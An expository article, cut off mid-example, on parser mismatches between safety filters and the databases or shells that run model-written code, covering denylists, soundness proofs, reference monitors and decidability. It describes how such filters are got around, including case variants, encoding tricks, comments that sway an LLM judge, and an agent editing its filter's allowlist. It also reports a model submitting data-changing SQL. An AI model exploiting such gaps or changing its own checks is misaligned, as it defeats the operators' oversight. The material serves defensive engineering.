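# Parser mismatch between safety filters and the engines that run model-written code

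## How model-written code reaches an engine, and where a filter sits

Language models write SQL queries, shell commands and other code that computers then run, often without anyone reviewing it first. To keep a model from deleting records or opening tables it shouldn't access, developers add a filter, which is a program that inspects the code and accepts or rejects it. Accepted code goes to the engine, the database server or command shell that runs it. The filter and the engine both take the code as text, but they may interpret the same text differently, so the engine can run something other than what the filter approved. Security researchers call this mismatch a parser differential, after the parser, the part of a program that turns text into a structure the program can act on.

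The machinery is easiest to see on a harmless case. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, put a model in front of Chicago's crime records, 8,643,493 incidents in a PostgreSQL database. Suppose a user asks how many thefts the city recorded in 2020. The model, here the generator, should write something like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM crime_incidents
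WHERE "CRIME_TYPE" = 'THEFT' AND "YEAR" = 2020;
```

### From characters to rows

The server receives a string of characters, which the lexer first groups into words, or tokens, such as the keyword SELECT, the name crime_incidents and the number 2020. In PostgreSQL, double quotes mark a name and single quotes mark a piece of text, so the server would read "THEFT" in double quotes as the name of a column. PostgreSQL also folds unquoted names to lower case, so YEAR without quotes becomes year, a column that does not exist. When Rao and colleagues gave the model only a one-sentence prompt, 33% of the queries from their simpler agent failed to execute, mostly because the double quotes around names were missing. Each engine has its own dialect, a version of SQL with particular rules for words, grammar and meaning.

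The parser then arranges the tokens into a syntax tree, which records what belongs with what and in which role:

```
SELECT statement
├─ output:  function call, name "count"
├─ from:    name "crime_incidents"
└─ where:   AND
            ├─ "CRIME_TYPE" = 'THEFT'
            └─ "YEAR" = 2020
```

At this stage the server has applied only fixed rules of syntax. According to PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage*, the parser does not look anything up in the system catalogs, the server's record of its tables, functions and types. It therefore cannot check whether crime_incidents exists or what kind of function count is. A second step looks up these names and produces a query tree, in which the call to count becomes an aggregate, a function that computes one value from many rows.

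PostgreSQL's *The Path of a Query* describes the remaining steps. A rewriting step applies stored rules, chiefly for views. A view is a saved query that behaves like a table, and if crime_incidents were a view, the server would replace it with the tables underneath it. The planner compares ways of getting the result, such as scanning the whole table or using an index, and picks the one it expects to run fastest. The executor runs that plan and returns one number.

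For a filter, the important division in this sequence comes after the syntax tree. A program outside the database can build the tree from the query text if it follows the right dialect, but it can't tell from the text what the names refer to. What looks like a table name may refer to a view over three other tables, and the query text would be the same.

### Where a filter can stand

Most filters sit between the generator and the engine. Rao and colleagues built two agents, and the fuller one has a validator in that position. It rejects any query containing UPDATE, DELETE, DROP, INSERT or ALTER, then passes the rest to PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command, which plans a query without running it. EXPLAIN uses the engine's own parser and catalogs, but it only checks whether the query would work, so the keyword check is the only test of whether the query should be allowed to run. When validation fails,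 the error message goes back to the generator, which gets at most two more attempts. This loop repaired all 160 first-pass failures in the experiment.

A filter can also act earlier, while the model is still writing. *GRID* (2026) describes a system that masks out, at each step, the tokens that the grammar or the user's role forbids, so a role limited to SELECT cannot produce a DELETE. *GRID* also includes a proof that no left-to-right mask of this kind can enforce certain policies. The standard example is a limit on which columns a role may see. The system checks these policies after parsing instead.

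Many filters now run in an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside programs, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through it. The protocol's overview page gives the example of a database server that offers tools for running queries, a description of the tables and some sample questions. One of the sample tools in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is execute_sql, which takes a region and a query, both plain strings. A check against the tool's declared format can confirm only that the query is a string. But the specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, which for this tool means judging an entire SQL program. Postgres MCP Lite, an open-source server for data analysts, starts by default in a restricted mode with SQL validation on.

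The last place a filter can sit is inside the database, after the database has matched the names in a query to tables. Both Chicago agents connect through a read-only database role, so even the agent without a validator cannot modify a record.

### Matching text, checking trees, asking a model

The crudest filter searches the raw characters of the code. The open-source Python library ractogateway checks model-written queries this way, using a single pattern of 14 entries, including INSERT, DELETE, DROP, GRANT and CALL. It rejects any query that contains one of them as a whole word, regardless of case. This is a denylist, which refuses what it lists and permits everything else, whereas an allowlist permits only what it lists. An omission from a denylist lets a harmful query through, perhaps without anyone noticing, while an omission from an allowlist blocks a legitimate query and somebody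 complains.

The theft query passes ractogateway's guard. A query that mentions the column UPDATED_ON also passes, because the pattern matches only whole words. But the pattern ignores the role a word plays in the query. REPLACE is on the list because in some dialects it begins a statement that overwrites rows, but in PostgreSQL it is a common function for editing text. The guard therefore refuses read-only queries that call the function, as well as a search for incidents whose description contains the word "call". Word rules like these can block a good deal of ordinary use. Rao and colleagues also applied one to the user's question to filter out irrelevant requests, and it rejected the same eight of 96 legitimate questions in every run.

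A filter of the second kind parses the query first and applies its rules to the syntax tree. sqldbagent, also open source, does this with SQLGlot, a parser library that covers many dialects:

1. It parses the text in the dialect set for that database, and rejects whatever fails to parse.
2. It requires exactly one statement.
3. In read-only mode, it requires that statement to be a query.
4. It compares the schemas the query names (groups of tables) with an allowlist, if the operator has set one.
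5. It searches the whole tree for 14 forbidden kinds of node, such as Delete, Drop, Copy and Grant.
6. It adds a row limit, or lowers one that is too high, and generates fresh SQL text from the tree.

The design combines allowlists with a denylist. The word "call" inside a quoted string doesn't trigger the filter, because the tree represents it as part of a piece of text. The drawback is that the rules inspect SQLGlot's tree, while the database builds its own with a different parser. sql-guardrail, another tree-based filter, doesn't change the query. According to its documentation, developers should run exactly the string they checked, or check again if they strip comments or tidy the text afterwards.

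Some developers use a second language model as the judge. It gets the query, perhaps with the user's question and a policy in plain English, and returns a verdict. It may catch things no pattern would, such as a legal query unrelated to the question. But it has no explicit grammar, so its reading can't be compared with the engine's rule by rule. It also shares a weakness with the model that wrote the query. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. A comment or a quoted string in the query might therefore sway the verdict. The article recommends using deterministic safeguards, which do not rely on a language model, to constrain what a system can do.

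### SQL injection, and a cure that does not carry over

Databases have had a problem with untrusted text for decades. In an ordinary web application, the programmer writes a query with gaps in it, and the program fills them with whatever a visitor types. The theft query might have gaps for the crime type and the year. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a year, the fragment becomes part of the query, which is called SQL injection. Poll (2024) observes in *Secure Input Handling* that input can do damage only once something parses or otherwise uses it, not while a program merely passes it around. The attack uses a normal feature of databases, the ability to run arbitrary SQL, so it doesn't need a bug in the database.

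The standard cure is the prepared statement. The programmer sends the query ahead of time with numbered placeholders where the values will go:

```sql
PREPARE count_crimes (text, int) AS
  SELECT COUNT(*) FROM crime_incidents
  WHERE "CRIME_TYPE" = $1 AND "YEAR" = $2;
```

PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* explains that the server parses, analyses and rewrites a statement when a program prepares it, and takes the values only when the program later asks to execute it. The parse tree already exists by then, so a value can only fill its slot in the tree, even if it looks like SQL. The manual presents prepared statements as a way to save time on repeated queries, but they also have a large security benefit. David C describes SQL injection as having peaked around 2010 and become rare on websites after better defaults and approaches took hold.

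Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave the first formal definition of the attack in 2006. They model the application as a function that builds a query by joining pieces, each piece being either a constant string from the programmer or an input from the user, possibly cleaned up. The programmer also picks a set U of permitted grammatical roles, such as numbers and names. A query then counts as an injection attack if two things hold:

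- the query as a whole parses;
- at least one input in it is *not* exactly the text under a single node of the syntax tree whose role is in U.

In the theft query, 2020 is allowed because it is exactly the text under one number node. An input containing a year plus an extra condition would be rejected, because it would include the number and some of the logic around it, and no single node covers exactly that text. The rule lets an input fill a place in the query's structure without changing that structure.

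Their program SQLCHECK puts markers around each input and parses the marked query with a grammar that allows markers only around permitted roles. They proved that it lets a query through if and only if the query is grammatical and not an attack as they define it. In tests on five web applications, each in two programming languages, it stopped all 36,848 attack attempts and passed all 7,648 legitimate queries, taking about three milliseconds per query. The proof applies to SQLCHECK's own grammar, so if a database accepts constructs that this grammar lacks, somebody has to add them to the grammar.

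When a model writes the whole query, the definition can be applied in two ways. One is to treat the model's text as the user's input. The input is then the entire query, which sits under the root of the tree. Every SELECT passes if U includes SELECT statements, whatever it selects, and every SELECT is an attack if U leaves them out, so the definition reduces to an allowlist of statement types. The other way is to treat the model as the programmer. There is then no user input, so nothing the model writes can be an attack, including a command to drop a table.

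In the original work, Su and Wassermann state outright that they take the constant strings to represent the programmer's intentions, and that a web application is not an interface for arbitrary interaction with the database. A text-to-SQL agent is close to being such an interface. Su and Wassermann also say that methods that restrict input to literal values, as prepared statements do, don't extend to applications that accept whole queries.

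The sql-guardrail documentation makes the same point about models, which write a new query each time and so leave no fixed shape to protect. A developer could still send the model's query through PREPARE, but that would only fix a shape nobody had approved, and PREPARE accepts a DELETE as readily as a SELECT. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, nonetheless lists parameterised queries (roughly the same thing as prepared statements) among the countermeasures to injection through natural language, alongside read-only execution and output validation. The advice is sound where developers write the templates and the model only supplies values. Such a system could count any type of crime in any year, but it could not answer questions its developers had not foreseen, and those questions are the main reason to have a model write SQL.

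### What developers ask the filter to guarantee

With no approved shape to compare against, the filter needs a policy, a rule about which effects are permitted. The most common policy is read-only access. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes an agent that runs its queries through an MCP server, with a guardrail against nine kinds of statement that change the database, for what the paper calls the "unlikely scenario" that the model writes one. The likelihood seems to depend on the model. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) counts data-changing statements across 6,416 agent transcripts. Sonnet 5 submitted 22 such statements on two tasks, and at least one reached the database, while GPT-5.6 showed no such hazard.

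Policies often restrict tables too. In that experiment, the governed versions of the agent worked under a list of forbidden operations and an allowlist of tables. The model's instructions included both lists, and a checker used them to validate every statement before execution. The runs tested only the instructions, so they don't show how well the checker works. sql-guardrail offers finer rules, down to single columns, and can require every query on a shared table to filter by the customer's account number. That number has to come from the login session, because the rule gives no protection if the model supplies it.

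A filter can also restrict which commands are permitted. In SQL this includes functions, since even a SELECT query can call one that stalls the server or reads a file from its disk. sql-guardrail has an optional allowlist for functions. For a coding agent with shell access, the policy might allow listing files and running tests but not deleting anything or opening a network connection.

These rules all concern what the code does, but a filter outside the engine can check only its text. A filter is called sound if it never accepts code whose effects break the policy, and several published read-only filters have proved unsound. Sql-guardrail's developers place it second in a stack of five safeguards, after the design of the prompt and tools and before a restricted database account, row-level access rules and a time limit on queries. They warn that anyone relying on the library alone is not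 safe.

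## What it means for a filter to be sound

Soundness connects a filter's verdict on a text with what happens when the engine runs that text. Let s be a text, and let σ be the session state, the settings of a live connection or shell that change how the engine reads or runs later text. Write E(s, σ) for the set of effects that running s in state σ can have, such as reading a table or deleting a row, and P for the set of effects the policy permits. A filter G is sound if this holds for every text s and every state σ in scope:

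```
if G accepts s, then E(s, σ) ⊆ P
```

A filter is sound if, within a stated scope, any text it accepts can have only permitted effects. Hardly any guarantee holds in every setting, so the developer has to state which settings it covers. *RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) does this for a program that checks machine code before Google's Chrome browser runs it. Its theorem assumes that the browser loads the code in a particular way, with the code and its data in separate parts of memory.

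Because the definition covers every text, a sound filter works equally well whether the code comes from a careful model or from one that an attacker has manipulated. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) contains a similar theorem about a monitor that allows or denies an AI agent's actions. The theorem covers any actions the agent might propose and assumes nothing about how the language model behaves, but it does assume that the monitor intercepts the actions and identifies them correctly.

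Conversely, G is complete if it accepts every text whose effects stay within P in all the states in scope. A filter that rejects everything is sound, because it never accepts anything harmful, and one that accepts everything is complete, but both are useless.

Papers use different terms for these properties. Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), call the errors of an unsound mechanism false negatives and those of an incomplete one false positives. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), use "transparency" for a property similar to completeness. A transparent monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), use "sound" in a different sense, for a parser that accepts only texts that belong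 to its language. By that definition, a perfect SQL parser is sound even though it accepts a command to drop a table.

### A robot with two commands

Take a robot that obeys two commands, "look" and "move", and does nothing when it receives any other word. The policy allows it to look but not to move. The robot's engine ignores letter case, while the filter compares words letter by letter. Here are two possible filters, a denylist containing only "move" and an allowlist containing only "look":

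| Text | What the robot does | Permitted? | Denylist of "move" | Allowlist of "look" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look | looks | yes | accepts | accepts |
| Look | looks | yes | accepts | rejects |
| move | moves | no | rejects | rejects |
| Move | moves | no | accepts | rejects |

The denylist is unsound because it accepts "Move", which is harmful. It is complete because it rejects only harmful text. The allowlist is sound but incomplete because it rejects "Look", which is harmless. The denylist's author has to know every way to spell "move", while the allowlist's author only needs to know what "look" does.

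The guardrail in *AgentNLQ* is also a denylist, and it forbids nine kinds of SQL statement. It is sound only if it recognises one of those nine in every text that makes the database change something. The list alone can't establish that, because it depends on everything the database can do.

A filter that accepted "look" in any mix of upper and lower case would get all four rows right. Few real policies are this easy to check. Ligatti and colleagues report a result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that a check on program text can enforce exactly the decidable properties, meaning those for which some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Whether an arbitrary program will ever delete a file is not decidable, so a filter for a full programming language cannot be both sound and complete.

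Giving up completeness can mean rejecting many applications. Ray and Ligatti prove, for a simplified version of SQL, that any application that always copies some user input unchanged into its queries is open to injection. To be sound, a tool that examines applications before they run must reject every application of this kind, and they are very common.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes the opposite choice in a verifier for shell commands, tested on 9,930 examples. Two of the verifier's checks use the shell's own parser and look up whether the named program exists. Under a policy that only valid commands may run, these checks are complete because they never reject a valid command, but unsound because they catch only half of the faulty ones. A further check on each command's options catches more errors, but it also rejects 198 valid commands whose options the verifier had failed to extract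 from the tools' help pages.

*Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor for AI agents faces this choice whenever it can only release or refuse an action, because authorisation often depends on what the user intended. Its solution is to hold doubtful effects and decide about them later. This requires a staging area, which a plain filter on text doesn't have.

### Four conditions that are enough

For a filter that parses its input, let F(s) be the structure that it builds from the text and tests against its rule. The filter rejects any text that doesn't parse. The engine builds a structure of its own, N(s, σ), which may depend on the session state, and the effects follow from that structure and the state. Four conditions together guarantee that the engine causes only permitted effects:

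- Same text: the engine runs the very text that the filter checked.
- Same reading: F(s) = N(s, σ) for every text s and every state σ in scope.
- Adequate rule: if the rule accepts a structure, running that structure in any state in scope has only effects in P.
- No other path: nothing reaches the engine unless the filter has accepted it.

The proof starts with any text t that the engine runs in a state σ in scope. Text can reach the engine only through the filter, so t reached it because the filter accepted some text s. By the same-text condition, t is s. The filter accepted s, so its rule accepted F(s), and by the same-reading condition F(s) is the structure N(s, σ) that the engine builds. The rule is adequate, so running that structure has only effects in P, which means E(s, σ) ⊆ P.

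Strictly, a filter meets the definition at the start if it reads s the same way the engine does and its rule is adequate, because that definition concerns only the filter's verdict on s. For the verdict to apply to what the engine runs, the engine must also receive the same text that the filter checked, and there must be no other path to the engine. Ray and Ligatti use "unsound" in a wider sense that covers failures of these last two conditions, and apply it to any mechanism that an application's output can get around.

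### How each condition can fail

Suppose the robot reads its command from a file. The filter opens the file, finds "look" and accepts it, and then another program changes the file to "move" before the robot opens it. The verdict was correct for the text the filter checked, but the robot ran different text. The same thing can happen by accident if a program between the filter and the robot corrects spelling. Morrisett and colleagues address this by proving that at every step of a run, the bytes in the program's code area are still the bytes that the checker analysed.

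The denylist that accepts "Move" fails the same-reading condition. Sassaman and colleagues found no proof that the grammars of several published SQL injection filters matched the database's, as the condition requires. One filter used a parser for the 1992 SQL standard with additions for MySQL, and another used a separate parser library. The exception was Dejector, which reuses PostgreSQL's own lexer and grammar and is therefore tied to one revision of the PostgreSQL parser.

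The problem also arises in machine code, because a single processor can decode the same bytes in more than one way. x86 instructions vary in length, so after a jump into the middle of one, the processor decodes a different series of instructions from there on. Chrome's rules therefore require jumps to land at the start of an instruction the checker decoded, and the checker rejects code that doesn't comply.

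A robot with a fixed camera would break the adequate-rule condition, because it has to roll around an object to look at it. The filter and the engine would agree about "look", but the robot would still move. Ray and Ligatti find a comparable fault in SQLCHECK, which Su and Wassermann had proved correct against their own definition of an attack. A function call fits under one node of the syntax tree, so if the developer has included function calls among the permitted roles, an input can call a function that disrupts the server, and the definition doesn't count this as an attack. The developer could exclude function calls, but Ray and Ligatti think it unclear how anyone would know exactly which roles to allow. Under the same definition, SQLCHECK also reports an attack when an application joins a file name and an extension from the user into one quoted string, although the user has supplied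 no code.

The last condition fails if the robot also has a handset that sends commands straight to its engine, because even a flawless filter can't check commands it never receives. Similar routes around the filter are easy to overlook in ordinary software because, as Ray and Ligatti point out, an application can send the programs it writes to files, other machines or its standard output, and listing all the routes is hard.

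### How much the two readings have to agree

The allowlist of "look" is sound even though the same-reading condition fails for it. The engine treats "Look" as a command, while the filter treats it as a word that isn't on its list. This disagreement is harmless because it only leads to a rejection, so the condition is stricter than safety requires.

The proof uses the condition only for texts that the filter accepts. It also doesn't need the two structures to be identical, as long as the rule would give both the same verdict. A weaker condition will therefore do:

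```
for every text s that the filter accepts and every σ in scope,
F(s) and N(s, σ) agree on everything the rule examines
```

If the rule accepted F(s), and N(s, σ) matches F(s) in everything the rule checks, then the rule would also accept N(s, σ), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Suppose a SQL rule checks only the type of statement and the tables it names. If the filter and the database order two arithmetic operations differently, the user may get an unexpected number, but the query still reads the same tables. A rule that requires each query to be limited to one customer's rows has to check how the conditions are grouped, and if the filter and the database group them differently, the query could expose another customer's data.

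A rule that examines less of each statement has to be adequate for a wider range of statements, so examining as little as possible is not necessarily best. A rule that checks only the kind of statement is adequate only if every statement of that kind is harmless, whatever functions it calls.

In *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify", 2021), Johnson, Thien and colleagues show how far the weaker condition can simplify a proof. Their checker, VeriWasm, inspects machine code compiled from WebAssembly, a format that browsers and cloud hosts use to run untrusted programs in isolation. Instead of modelling hundreds of processor instructions, they modelled nineteen, which keep only the behaviour that isolation depends on. One of the nineteen stands for roughly eight real instructions. They did not verify the disassembler, which turns raw bytes into instructions, so it remains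 partly an assumption that VeriWasm and the processor read the code the same way. They acknowledge that a bug in the disassembler could lead to bugs in the checking.

A system can avoid comparing the filter's parser with the engine's by using one compiler both to check model-written code and to turn it into a running program. *LACUNA* (2026) does this, so its guarantee is as good as the compiler's soundness.

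### Why a test score does not measure soundness

The robot's denylist would make no mistakes on a test of 10,000 commands written all in lower case, yet it is unsound. The allowlist is sound, even though it would reject most commands that users typed with capital letters and so score badly on a test made up of them. Soundness is a claim about all texts, while accuracy depends on which texts are in the test set. How useful a clean test record is depends on where those texts came from.

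A test can prove a filter unsound by finding one text that the filter accepts and that has a forbidden effect. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) searches for such texts by giving commands to the filters of coding agents and observing what the same commands do in a real shell.

Failing to find a case proves much less. Morrisett and colleagues compared their model of the x86 processor with a real one on more than 10 million instructions, which took about 60 hours. The model had one wrong bit in a rare form of a common instruction, but the tests missed it because the test programs came from a compiler, and compilers avoid that form. The researchers found the error when they tried and failed to prove that no sequence of bytes could stand for two different instructions.

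Johnson and colleagues had a similar experience when they tried to prove VeriWasm sound. They discovered that, despite their best efforts at testing, they had forgotten four checks, and missing any one of them would have made the checker unsound. They measured completeness on benchmarks, where the finished checker accepted all 119 programs, 103 of them from the cloud company Fastly. Proving soundness and testing completeness seems sensible, since wrong rejections are the errors that users report.

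Proofs also have a weakness, because they concern a model of the engine rather than the engine itself. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a checker for automatic changes to programs in Scratch, a language made of graphical blocks. A machine-checked proof establishes soundness for an abstract model of the language. When the researchers attacked the working checker and confirmed the results on the real Scratch engine, they still found changes that it wrongly accepted, typically because it had overlooked some way to observe a program's behaviour. They fixed these errors, and the checker wrongly accepted none of the 4,278 altered programs in a test campaign.

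*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, discusses "tiger teams", groups of experts who test a system by trying to break into it. No team was known to have failed at the time, but Anderson writes that if one did, one could conclude only that the security of the system was unknown.

### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and had to assume that some users would write hostile programs. Anderson's report proposed building these systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

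"Always invoked" is the no-other-path condition. Anderson used it to fault a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was off most of the time the operating system was working on the program's behalf. Even if the operating system is counted as part of the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions made it much too large to verify.

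Being tamper-proof keeps the conditions for soundness true over time. If an agent can edit its filter's allowlist or restart the filter in a less restricted mode, any earlier proof of soundness does not cover the changed filter.

The size requirement exists so that someone can verify that the conditions hold. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson takes "small enough" to mean that the mechanism can be proved correct. Morrisett and colleagues proved the correctness of a checker written in about 80 lines of a proof assistant's language. Google's own checker had about 600 statements, and early versions contained exploitable bugs. If a SQL filter relies on a general-purpose parser, the parser is part of the mechanism, because a parser bug can change the filter's verdict.

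Recent systems for AI agents place the monitor at different points. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks each tool call, message between agents, and call to the language model. *Kairos* puts its monitor on the host computer, where it inspects all input and output. The placement matters for the no-other-path condition because if a tool starts a shell script, a monitor that checks only the tool call won't check the commands inside the script.

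Anderson thought that a secure query system was feasible even on the flawed machines of 1972, as long as the people building and maintaining it were trustworthy. The system would have to check every reference to the database, and users could have access only to the query system, with no way to do general programming in it. An agent whose only tool is a restricted database connection can come close to meeting these conditions, but a coding agent with a shell can't, because people use it for general programming.

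## What formal-language theory says about two parsers agreeing

The same-reading condition requires the filter and the engine to build matching structures from every text in scope. There are infinitely many possible texts, so testing them one at a time can't establish this. Formal-language theory studies when a procedure can use the two parsers' rules alone to decide whether the condition holds, which depends on how complicated those rules are.

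### Three classes of language

In formal-language theory, a language is a set of texts, and a grammar is a finite set of rules for generating those texts. Each class of languages has a matching kind of machine, which reads a text from left to right and then accepts or rejects it.

A *regular* language needs only a fixed amount of memory. "One or more digits" is an example, because the machine only has to remember whether it has seen a digit yet and whether it has seen anything else. Regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use every day, describe languages of this class. (Some programming languages extend them with features that go beyond it.)

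For a *deterministic context-free* language, the machine also has a stack, a pile of symbols that it can change only at the top, and it never has a choice of moves. One such language consists of some number of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing ones:

```
S → ( S )  |  ( )
```

The machine adds a symbol to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. A machine with fixed memory can't do this, because the brackets may nest more deeply than it can count. Programmers usually write grammars for this class in a form called LR, and an LR parser takes time proportional to the length of the text.

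In the wider class of *context-free* languages, the machine may have to guess. The usual example is the set of even-length palindromes made of 0 and 1, such as 0110:

```
S → 0 S 0  |  1 S 1  |  (nothing)
```

The machine can push the first half onto a stack and compare it with the second half, but nothing in the text marks the middle, so it has to try every possible midpoint.

A grammar is ambiguous if it gives some text more than one syntax tree. The palindrome grammar is unambiguous, since the outermost pair of digits determines which rule comes first, the next pair determines the second, and so on, but its language is not deterministic. Every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar, but the converse is false. Sassaman and colleagues wrote in 2011 that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic, and the palindromes are a counterexample. This matters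 in practice because the most useful theorem about comparing parsers covers deterministic grammars, so a developer who has shown only that a grammar is unambiguous can't rely on that theorem.

### Validating the whole command against a smaller language

In the early 2000s, the usual advice was to check input with regular expressions, and developers argued over whether to list good inputs or bad ones. Hansen and Patterson (2005), in *Guns and Butter*, thought this argument missed the point because regular expressions are too weak to do either for most inputs. They quote a PHP textbook's warning that rejecting one percent of valid data is far more annoying than letting through ten percent of invalid data. They reply that both are errors, and that a strong enough tool makes neither.

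Their Theorem 1 is that if generating a language L takes a machine of at least strength M, then validating a text against L also takes a machine of at least strength M. The proof is that if a weaker machine could validate the text, M would not be the minimum. Their example is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, which is the bracket language in other symbols. Any regular expression that accepts all of these texts also accepts some with unequal numbers of a's and b's.

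Hansen and Patterson prove in Theorem 2 that validation must cover at least the syntactic context of an input, which they define as the largest part of the command whose structure the input can change. In a login query with a gap for the password, a password containing SQL can alter the condition around it, so checking the password alone is not enough. They found the context hard to predict, so they recommend validating the entire command. When a model writes the entire query, the context is that query plus anything a program adds afterwards, such as a row limit.

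Parsing the command is still not enough, because an injected query is usually grammatical SQL. Hansen and Patterson therefore validate against a sublanguage, a restricted part of SQL that contains only safe commands. Their Lemma 1 shows how to build a sublanguage by deleting rules from the full language's grammar while keeping the same start symbol. Whatever the smaller grammar generates also belongs to the full language, because the full grammar contains all of its rules. In their example, the remaining rules produce a single login query with two gaps for text.

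For filters, the lemma's usefulness extends to parse trees. A text's derivation in the smaller grammar is also a derivation in the full one, so the two grammars share a parse tree for every text the smaller one accepts. If the full grammar is unambiguous, that tree is the only one. Dejector, the SQL validator, builds its smaller grammar this way, keeping only the PostgreSQL grammar rules needed to produce a set of known-good queries.

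Hansen and Patterson don't present their method as a complete solution. A programmer can still pick a sublanguage that permits something harmful, and they note that detecting this is undecidable in general. In the terms used earlier, their method helps with the same-reading condition and leaves the adequate-rule condition to the programmer.

### When a simple pattern is strong enough

Theorem 1 is correct, but it concerns exact recognition: accepting all of L and nothing else. A sound filter doesn't have to accept all of anything. Suppose it accepts only texts of this form, with exactly four digits in the gap:

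```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM crime_incidents WHERE "YEAR" = ____;
```

There are 10,000 such texts, and a regular expression can match exactly those. If the developer has confirmed that this query is harmless for any year, the filter is sound, even though SQL as a whole is not a regular language. Similarly, in the bracket language, a pattern that accepts only one, two or three matched pairs never accepts an unmatched text.

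Hansen and Patterson's own example belongs to this simple class. Their safe sublanguage is a fixed query with two gaps, which a regular expression can describe. They validate it with a stack machine, although they recommend using the weakest mechanism that works, which here would be a regular expression.

Gaps for numbers are safer than gaps for text because a gap that admits only the digits 0 to 9 has no closing mark to misread. A piece of text ends at a quotation mark, and which bytes count as a quotation mark depends on the character encoding. Sassaman and colleagues point to two PostgreSQL vulnerabilities from 2006 in which a validator that assumed one byte per character could accept a string that the server, using a multibyte encoding, would end early.

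Patterns can even handle some nesting. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing* (2026), show that matched brackets form a regular language if their depth is limited. Their machine has one state for each possible series of unclosed brackets, plus one for rejection. It needs five states for one kind of bracket with a maximum depth of three, but 2,048 for two kinds with a maximum depth of ten, so the method is practical only for shallow nesting.

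Soundness depends on whether the pattern accepts too little or too much. Sassaman and colleagues criticise a family of tools for blocking SQL injection that accepted too much. These tools analysed an application's source code to work out which queries it could send, then widened that set to a regular language to keep the analysis manageable. The widened set included queries the application would never send, and the tools let them through. One research team defended the widening by saying that, in practice, they had not found code that builds the nested structures a regular language can't capture. Sassaman and colleagues found four sets of rules in PostgreSQL's grammar that produce such structures, including the rules for bracketed SELECT statements and for ordinary expressions, which appear nearly everywhere in the grammar.

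So Theorem 1 is an objection to a pattern meant to cover SQL in general, but it hardly applies to a list of approved templates. Templates, like prepared statements, don't cover every legitimate query.

### Which comparisons a procedure can settle

We can state soundness as a question about languages. Let A be the set of texts the filter accepts, and S the set of texts whose effects stay within the policy in every state in scope. The filter is sound if A is contained in S, complete if S is contained in A, and both if the two sets are equal. When grammars describe both sets, the standard results of formal-language theory apply. Lucas and colleagues collect the results on emptiness, equivalence and trees, and Sassaman and colleagues give those on containment for context-free grammars.

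| Question | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Context-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiness: does a grammar generate any text at all? | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Equivalence: do two grammars generate the same texts? | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Containment: does one grammar generate only texts that the other also generates? | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Same trees: do two grammars generate the same texts with trees of the same shape? | decidable | decidable | decidable |

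Undecidability means that no algorithm can determine for every pair of grammars whether they accept the same texts. A particular pair may still have an easy proof, as with any sublanguage built by Lemma 1. A program can also run both parsers on every text in order of length, and it will eventually find a text that only one of them accepts, if such a text exists. If none exists, the program runs forever without proving that the parsers agree.

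Databases limit the length of a query, so the set of possible queries is finite, and a big enough list of precomputed answers could in principle settle every question in the table. Lucas and colleagues make this point about file formats, and add that such lists would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

If a filter's parser and an engine's parser both come from deterministic grammars, a procedure exists that will determine whether they accept the same texts. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (2023), date this result to 1997. Few people are likely to run the procedure, which Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), call hardly practical for software developers.

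Equivalence is decidable even though containment isn't, which seems odd because two sets are equal exactly when each contains the other. But when two sets are unequal, an equivalence test doesn't reveal which one has the extra texts. A useful filter accepts much less than its engine does, so comparing A with the engine's full language will always give "no". Equivalence is the right test for the two parsers before the filter applies its rule. For the filter's final verdicts, the relevant question is the harder one of containment.

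There is a useful exception. If A is regular and S is deterministic context-free, then containment is decidable:

1. A is contained in S exactly when no text is both in A and outside S.
2. The texts outside S also form a deterministic context-free language, because deterministic languages stay deterministic when the verdicts are swapped.
3. A machine can check both requirements at once by running the fixed-memory machine for A beside the stack machine for the texts outside S. The combination needs only one stack, so its language is context-free.
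4. Emptiness is decidable for context-free languages, so a procedure can determine whether any such text exists.

If A also needed a stack, the combined machine in step 3 would have two, and a machine with two stacks can do anything a general-purpose computer can. This is a reason, apart from speed, to prefer simple filters. A developer with 200 query templates and a deterministic grammar of the queries considered safe could use a program to check every text the templates allow.

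Steps 3 and 4 also work with the roles changed. Given a context-free grammar for the filter and a regular set of forbidden texts, such as those with a certain keyword outside quotation marks, a procedure can determine whether the grammar accepts any text in the set.

### The same texts with different trees

Two parsers can accept exactly the same texts and still disagree about all the interesting ones. These two grammars both generate subtractions, with n standing for any number:

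```
Grammar 1:   E → E - n  |  n
Grammar 2:   E → n - E  |  n
```

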